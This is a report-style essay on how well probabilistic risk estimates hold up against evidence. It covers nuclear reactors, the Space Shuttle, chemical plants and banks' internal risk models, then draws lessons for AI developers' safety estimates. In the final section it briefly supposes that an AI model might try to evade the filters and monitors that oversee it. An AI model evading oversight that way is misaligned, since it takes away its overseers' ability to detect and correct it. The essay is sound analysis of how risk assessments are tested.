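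The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, two of the problems Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study had ranked highly. Bartel notes that Rasmussen's team had not foreseen that operators would misread an instrument and turn off the pumps, and that it had analysed a different make of reactor. The accident therefore broadly supports the study's ranking but does not show that analysts could have predicted the event.

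The accident was weaker evidence about the overall meltdown rate. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If meltdowns happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2%. At once in 4,000, the top of the study's range, the chance was about 10%. The accident made the higher rate more credible but did not rule out the lower one.

Near misses provide more data. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka examined reports of problems at American plants from 1969 to 1979. They estimated how likely each problem had been to end in serious core damage, and counted an event with a 1% chance as a hundredth of an accident. Adding these fractions gave a rate between one accident per 590 reactor-years and one per 220, at least 30 times the Rasmussen estimate. The industry disputed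 the result. The method still requires a model of what could have happened next, but it uses data on what went wrong in real plants, including mistakes nobody had put in a fault tree.

### Numerical safety goals

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to each of two risks its neighbours face: dying in an accident and dying from cancer. Americans had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal limits the added risk to 1 in 2 million a year.

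The number of people an accident kills near a reactor depends on the weather, the evacuation and the local population. The NRC therefore also uses core damage frequency, the estimated rate of accidents that seriously damage the reactor's fuel, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If 100 reactors exactly met this benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century.

Since 1998, NRC guidance has used core damage frequency when plant owners ask to change their equipment or procedures. The NRC will generally consider a change that raises this frequency by less than 1 in a million per year. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000, and it normally rejects anything larger. For example, testing a pump less often might add 5 in a million. A plant with a total of 1 in 20,000 could get permission for this, but one with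 a total of 1 in 5,000 normally could not. Staff must also consider backup systems and safety margins, so the number alone does not determine the decision.

Aviation regulators derived their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave a target of one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. Regulators then made a round guess that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the target equally among them.

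Flight records can check the target for all system failures combined much better than the targets for individual failures. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log 15 million hours annually, enough to expect one or two accidents from system failures at the combined target rate. The same fleet would need 67 years to fly a billion hours. The sociologist John Downer argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) that people can know how reliable jetliners are but not how reliable reactors are. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft, and manufacturers change the designs cautiously, so old records remain a guide to new models. There are far fewer reactors, and their designs vary more.

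### How NASA defended one in 100,000

NASA had distrusted probabilities since the Apollo programme. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in *The Space Shuttle* (1989) that General Electric had calculated that the chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back safely was less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do irreparable harm and wanted no more of them. Six of the seven Apollo missions that set out to land then succeeded, and all seven crews came home, so NASA had some reason to think the calculation was badly wrong. Bartel adds that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but found the results so uncertain that it began to abandon them at about the time the nuclear industry took them up.

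On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

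*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 earlier successes were weak evidence about which estimate was right, since a run like that had a 79% chance even if one flight in 100 failed. The accident was much stronger evidence, and it favoured the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22%, nearly 900 times the 0.025% chance at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

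A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials had defended their optimism in February 1985, in data for a safety analysis of space probes that would carry plutonium. They objected that the rockets in the officer's count had carried no people, and wrote that on a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They described their approach as engineering judgement instead of numerical probability.

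Feynman asked whether NASA officials meant that the probability of mission success was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that they rejected the historical record of rockets while citing NASA's own history of success, and that engineering judgement could not explain why managers disagreed so strongly with their engineers.

The estimates for a failure of the Shuttle's main engines show that the division was less tidy than engineers against managers.

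| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made a rough estimate from the engines' test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implies at least one surprise per 500 engine-missions, not counting faults NASA already knew about. He did not claim much precision, but readers could follow his steps and dispute them.

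### Safety margins that moved

NASA may not have based any launch decision on the low figure. It held a Flight Readiness Review before each flight, and Feynman found that the criteria gradually became less strict. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the solid rockets. Officials spoke of a "safety factor of three" because the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

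Officials also had a formula for predicting the erosion, which engineers had fitted to test data. Erosion in some tests was twice the prediction, which gave officials reason to expect worse damage than the formula predicted, but they treated its results as exact.

The definition of failure changed in a similar way for the engine's turbine blades. American aviation rules count a crack as a failure, and many of the blades cracked. NASA first limited the blades' running time to the shortest time at which it had found a crack. It was later argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that inspecting the blades and replacing cracked ones might be safe, but the new definition made the record look perfect without any change to the blades.

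Feynman thought that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he left open whether the exaggeration was meant for people inside NASA or outside it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he said NASA had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. The evidence is consistent with NASA using the figure to justify the Shuttle to outsiders, particularly because the 1985 document supported a safety case for carrying plutonium. It is also consistent with managers believing the figure themselves.

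NASA took up probabilistic risk assessment after the *Challenger* accident. Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analyst Teri Hamlin and colleagues estimated the risk of earlier flights by removing later repairs and improvements from their model. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), they put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at about 1 in 9 on the first nine flights, about 1 in 10 on the later flights up to *Challenger*, and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

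Even the engineers who said 1 in 100 had apparently been too optimistic by a factor of ten. But these estimates come from a model, and the analysts knew about hazards that nobody had recognised in 1981. By their figures, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, so either it was lucky or the estimates are somewhat too high. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

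### When several teams assess the same plant

If risk assessment measures something real, separate teams should get similar answers for the same plant. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with ammonia facilities. *Uncertainties in Chemical Risk Assessment* (Amendola, Contini and Ziomas, 1992) describes the first exercise, in which eleven teams' risk estimates varied greatly.

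Seven teams took part in the second exercise, ASSURANCE (Lauridsen et al., *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, 2002). For some accidents, their frequency estimates differed by orders of magnitude, and they also disagreed about the consequences. The differences came from the teams' assumptions, data and calculation methods. If two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one is wrong by a factor of 30 or more. A regulator with a fixed limit on risk could approve or reject the same plant depending on which consultant the owner hired.

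The teams that used probabilities still agreed well on which accidents mattered most. Teams that ranked accidents by their consequences alone reached quite different conclusions. This supports the NRC's instruction to trust comparisons more than totals, but only among analysts who use the same method, which can lead them all to make the same mistakes.

*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014), by the safety engineers Andrew Rae, Rob Alexander and John McDermid, argues that nobody has adequately shown that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for its purpose. Defenders usually respond to a bad result by distinguishing good assessments from bad ones, which Rae and colleagues say helps only if people can tell which kind they have before an accident. They collected the flaws that critics and peer reviewers had found in risk assessments and arranged them in a maturity model, a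 scale for rating how well developed an assessment is. Some flaws prevent another team from repeating the work, while others make a repeatable answer inaccurate. An assessor can use the list to find faults, but an assessment with none of these flaws could still give a wrong estimate.

### Explaining failures away

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) asks why confidence in nuclear risk assessment survived, and finds four arguments that allowed experts to disown the accident.

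| Defence | Claim | Example after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | The assessment did not fail | The tsunami was larger than the plant's designers had assumed |
| Relevance | The failure says little about other plants | The reactors were old, or Japanese regulation was unusually poor |
| Compliance | The calculation was sound, but people broke the rules | The operator, TEPCO, had covered up breaches |
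| Redemption | Experts have found the error and corrected it | Regulators reviewed their treatment of floods and power failures |

Downer accepts that each argument contains some truth, but he worries that together they can be used to excuse almost any accident, so that no event ever counts against the method. Officials can then keep presenting meltdowns as too improbable to plan for, which he thinks is partly why Japan was so badly prepared.

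The first and third defences are weak if the estimate is meant to measure the risk to the public. People living near a plant are exposed to tsunamis larger than the plant was designed to withstand and to managers who hide faults, so an estimate that omits these covers only part of their risk. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, well above the plant's defences, but ordered more study instead of building higher ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) that plants' risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do in practice.

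The redemption defence is harder to dismiss, because good scientists also correct their errors. Readers can test it by checking whether later estimates predict accidents better, but accidents are too rare to settle this quickly. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. The chance of such a record is about 64% if the true rate is one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years and about 22% if it is one per 3,000.

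The second figure is one estimate of the historical rate worldwide. The Ecologist's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (2014), another piece by Downer, compares it with the manufacturer Areva's claim of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its new EPR reactor. The historical rate is more than 500 times higher, but it includes Chernobyl and other old designs, so it cannot directly refute a claim about a new one. It is only about seven times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, and close to the top of that study's range, 1 in 4,000. Downer's criticism is therefore strongest for the very low modern figures, which no existing record can test.

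In a later paper, *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, Downer writes that it is often more fruitful to temper accusations of deception against experts by recognising how ambiguous such complicated claims are.

### What the method is good for

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can accept much of this criticism and still value the work. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis committee, said 40 years later that the Reactor Safety Study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Other defenders put less weight on the frequencies and think the main benefit is that analysts have to write down every assumption and find out which weaknesses matter most.

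The study found a weakness at Surry, a plant in Virginia, where valves separated the high-pressure water around the core from low-pressure emergency pipes outside the containment building. If the valves failed, the pipes could burst, and radioactive material would bypass the containment. This accident, which the study labelled "V", could also disable the emergency cooling. The finding led the NRC, in April 1981, to order more than 30 plants with similar arrangements to test the valves for leaks.

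Suppose there are two valves in a row, and each has a 1% chance a year of failing unnoticed. After ten years without a test, the chance that both have failed is about 0.9%. If staff test and repair the valves every year, both must fail in the same year, and the chance of that happening over the decade is about 0.1%. Testing makes a double failure about nine times less likely, and this ratio would be much the same if the true failure rate were half or twice as high. The engineers could therefore justify the tests without knowing the plant's total risk.

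Other findings took longer to have an effect. The study also identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger, but Bartel notes that the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

The defence has limits, because a ranking can be wrong too. The Lewis committee did not accept the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added little to the risk. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Later studies found that at some plants, fires and earthquakes could contribute as much to the risk as all the internal failures Rasmussen's team had concentrated on.

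A good ranking of risks also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the tiles that protected the Shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They calculated that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, and warned that insulation could break off during launch and hit the tiles. NASA could use this to decide which tiles to inspect most carefully. In 2003, NASA lost the Shuttle *Columbia* and a second crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam struck a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. The study had not described this exact accident, because it covered only the tiles. But foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

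## Banks' internal risk models

Reactor meltdowns and Shuttle losses are too rare to show whether organisations understate their risks when a high estimate would cost them money. Banks offer better evidence. The largest banks calculate the risk of their own trading and lending, and regulators use the results to set how much capital each bank must hold. Losses are frequent enough for researchers to check the estimates.

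Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks usually regard it as more expensive than borrowing. A bank that reports more risk may have to raise more capital, lend less or pay smaller dividends, so it has a reason to keep its reported risk low.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely in a given period. If a bank's one-day VaR is $23.3 million at 99% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. VaR does not measure how much more, so the loss on that day could be $24 million or $2 billion.

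Suppose the daily changes in a portfolio's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. On one day in 100, the portfolio loses more than 2.33 standard deviations, so the VaR is $23.3 million. A real bank must also decide how many years of market data to use and how closely prices move together, and these choices can change the result considerably.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published rules for banks that use such models to calculate the capital they need for their trading. A bank converts its one-day VaR to a ten-day figure, typically by multiplying it by the square root of ten, and then multiplies the result by at least three. The bank in the example would need about $221 million. If it assumed a standard deviation of $8 million instead of $10 million, it would need $177 million.

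Regulators check the models by counting exceptions, days when a bank loses more than its VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three a year. A bank with up to four is in the green zone and faces no penalty. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where it needs more capital and has to show that its model is sound. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, and regulators may stop it from using its own model.

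In the example, the bank that assumed $8 million would have a nine in ten chance of leaving the green zone within a year, compared with one in ten for a bank with an accurate model. But the penalty comes only after the bank has benefited from the lower requirement, and by then it may be easier for the bank to raise capital.

### Trading losses at banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks take advantage of this delay. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model would produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and fell to 0.15 afterwards.

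Banks had more exceptions after their equity, a measure of capital, had fallen, so their reported figures were least reliable when regulators most needed them. When a bank's equity relative to its assets was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, over twice the sample average. Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

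Greater risk-taking alone does not explain the pattern, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have one exception in 100 days. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average to allow for lasting differences in skill, and compared banks within the same quarter to allow for market-wide shocks.

Some banks' models might still have become less accurate, without any intent to mislead, just as their capital fell. To test this, the researchers compared banks near the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters may still avoid the yellow zone, while a bank with four will probably enter it and so has less to lose from further exceptions. The two banks' models should be about equally good. Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, those on the green side averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next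 quarter and those on the yellow side averaged 2.48.

This comparison is imprecise because only 24 observations in the full sample were on the yellow side. Exceptions also tend to cluster when markets are turbulent, so a bank with five recent exceptions may just have a model that is slow to adjust. Slow adjustment less easily explains why low equity had a larger effect on the yellow side than on the green side, although that result is also imprecise because of the small sample.

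### Different estimates for the same loan

The Basel II rules of 2007 let banks use their own models for loans as well. The main input is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to meet its debts within a year. A higher probability raises the loan's risk weight, which is the percentage of the loan that counts when regulators calculate required capital. Two banks that lend to the same company should arrive at similar probabilities, because they are estimating the same event.

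Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used American regulators' records of large loans that several banks make jointly. They compared each of 15 banks' risk estimates, covering nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013, with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

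Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of the probability that borrowers would default. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate was 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. Lowering the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces a typical risk weight from 90% to 75%. With a capital requirement of 8%, a bank with $100 million of such loans would need $6 million in capital instead of $7.2 million.

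Plosser and Santos considered several innocent explanations for the low estimates. Incompetence should produce errors in both directions, but these estimates were consistently low. A bank that is relaxed about risk might hold little capital and honestly give low estimates, but the pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. The pattern was also stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, where regulators have less public information to check the estimate against.

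The interest rates that banks charged support the same conclusion. At banks with little capital, the reported probabilities explained less of the variation in interest rates, which suggests that these banks knew things about their borrowers that they left out of the estimates. Only eight banks had enough loans for this test.

The study has no data on which borrowers later defaulted, so it shows that some banks' estimates were lower than their peers' but not that they were wrong. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) also found large differences between nine American banks' estimates for the same loans. Only a few of the banks set default probabilities consistently above or below the median, but more differed consistently in how much they expected to lose after a default.

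### When an estimate starts to count

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' risk estimates with actual defaults on German loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Forty-five banks were moving to the new system one portfolio at a time, as regulators approved their models, so the same bank produced some estimates that determined its required capital and others that did not.

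| | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate determined capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual yearly default rate, lowest to highest | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Average risk weight under the new formula | 59% | 49% |

The estimates used to set capital requirements were below the actual default rate in all five years. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans if they had used actual default rates.

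The main test compares two banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year, when only one of the estimates affected its bank's capital. That estimate was 22% to 29% lower. A recession or an unusual borrower cannot explain the gap, because both banks were assessing the same company in the same economy. Poor models are also an unlikely explanation, because regulators had approved the better models first, and these were better at identifying which borrowers would default. The banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, so they probably knew that the risk was higher.

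As in the American study, the bias was larger at banks with less capital. Plosser and Santos found a stronger effect for risky borrowers, while Behn and colleagues found a stronger one for safe borrowers. Both findings could be right, because the first study measured the bias in percentage points and the second measured it in proportion to the estimate. For example, lowering a 5% probability to 4.5% is a bigger change in percentage points than lowering 0.5% to 0.35%, but a smaller change in proportion.

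Behn and colleagues found that an existing loan's estimated probability of default hardly changed when it moved to the new system, so banks do not seem to have simply lowered their old estimates. The underestimation was worse for new loans. In 2009 it was about 0.8 percentage points greater for loans from the year after the reform than for loans from the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. For example, bank staff might favour borrowers whose risk the model underestimates, which would make the model less accurate without anyone altering it.

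### JPMorgan's new model

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) examines a single case in enough detail to show who made particular decisions and why, which statistics from many banks cannot. In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts.

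That January, the office's VaR exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the bank over its $125 million limit. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and chief risk officer John Hogan approved a temporary increase in the bankwide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the bank's Model Review Group approved a new VaR model that an analyst in the investment office had developed for the derivatives.

The new model cut the measured risk by about half. In April, JPMorgan reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million for the same positions.

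The Senate investigators, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), found that the bank had rushed to adopt the new model while the office was over both limits. The bank had not obtained the required approval from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Managers and traders regularly received reports that the portfolio had exceeded its risk limits, but these breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit".

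JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that staff running the new model had to copy data into spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the correct calculation gives 20 ÷ 100, or 20%, but the spreadsheet gave 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. The task force also said that the Model Review Group was under pressure to approve the model quickly and may therefore have been more willing to overlook its flaws.

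The case shows why it can be hard to separate incentives from honest error. Incentives could have mattered even if the mistake was accidental. People who had expected and wanted a lower VaR had little reason to question one, but if a mistake had doubled the VaR, they would probably have looked for it straight away.

VaR limits are supposed to restrain trading when the VaR figure is high. At JP Morgan they did so only weakly, and the wish to keep trading contributed to a model change that lowered the figure. The bank then reported the lower figure to investors, and the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records concern that the bank had not adequately disclosed its risks when it changed the model.

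### How risk departments use their models

Researchers who interviewed risk managers found that banks with similar models used them in very different ways. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes distinguishes between "quantitative enthusiasts" and "quantitative sceptics" among chief risk officers. The enthusiasts wanted risk figures to become part of the bank's formal system for measuring performance, while the sceptics treated models as one input to their judgement and wanted to contribute their expertise to important decisions.

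In a hypothetical example, two trading desks each earn $10 million a year, but the bank's model assigns $50 million of risk capital to one and $100 million to the other, so their returns on that capital are 20% and 10%. At an enthusiast's bank, a formula might give the first desk more money and larger bonuses without further discussion, which would be substitution. A sceptic might first ask whether the model had missed a danger at that desk.

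Mikes's *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* draws on detailed studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. Some risk departments kept extending measurement to new kinds of risk, while others concentrated on describing possible futures to senior managers and giving opinions on emerging dangers. Mikes argues that the spread of risk measurement is not inevitable, because it depends on each department's "calculative culture", its shared attitude to what numbers can do. She doesn't treat either attitude as right for every bank.

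In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. The managers competed with other specialists for the attention of decision-makers. They gained influence partly through personal connections and partly through "toolmaking", the study's term for adopting, using and reworking tools such as models and reports. An accurate estimate may therefore have little effect if its author has no access to decision-makers, or if they cannot use it in the form they receive.

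Risk managers may exaggerate their influence in interviews, and the studies cover too few banks to represent the whole industry. They also do not establish whether enthusiasts or sceptics avoided more losses. The studies do show that a bank's written description of a method is a poor guide to how the bank uses it. Two banks could publish identical descriptions of a VaR model, but one might use it to settle decisions and the other to start discussions.

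### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have some of the same incentives as banks. They choose the methods for assessing their own products, and may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards if the estimated risk is too high. The bank studies suggest that bias is most likely when a company is under financial pressure and has a lot of discretion. Nobody has shown this for AI developers, though. Few of them publish risk estimates, and no regulation ties their costs to those estimates as directly as the capital rules do for banks.

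Developers also have far more room than banks to choose a convenient figure. The banks in these studies understated risk by roughly a fifth to a third, whereas the top of Anthropic's published range for the danger from novel weapons is 400 times the bottom. A developer could choose a value near the bottom of such a range without contradicting its own analysis, and no one could detect a bias of 20%.

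The greatest difference is in the data available to test the estimates. A bank can compare its value-at-risk (VaR) estimates with about 250 daily results a year, while even decades without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence about its probability. Even frequent data may reveal little about extreme events. Banks' losses very rarely exceeded VaR from 2002 to 2006, then did so repeatedly in the financial crisis. Similarly, an AI developer can count how often its filters or monitors fail in ordinary use, but a good record there would not show how they would perform against a determined attacker or a model trying to evade them.

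Researchers could still adapt the designs of the two loan studies, because neither relies on observing a catastrophe. Several evaluators could separately estimate how long a skilled person would need to get past a model's safeguards, and researchers could compare the developer's estimate with the median. If developers' estimates were usually the most reassuring, that would suggest bias, although developers may also know more about their safeguards than outsiders do. Alternatively, a company could ask one group of staff for an estimate that will affect a release and another group for the same estimate when it will not.

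JPMorgan's corrected VaR is also a useful precedent for checking a revised capability threshold against the old one. The bank published results from both models for the same quarter, so anyone could see how much of the apparent fall in risk came from the change of method.

Bank regulators have responded to biased estimates partly by relying on them less. The Basel III rules restrict banks' modelling choices and limit how far a bank's own model can reduce its required capital. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain capability level, which a developer could not avoid by producing a lower risk estimate. Such a rule would sometimes require more protection than a model needed.
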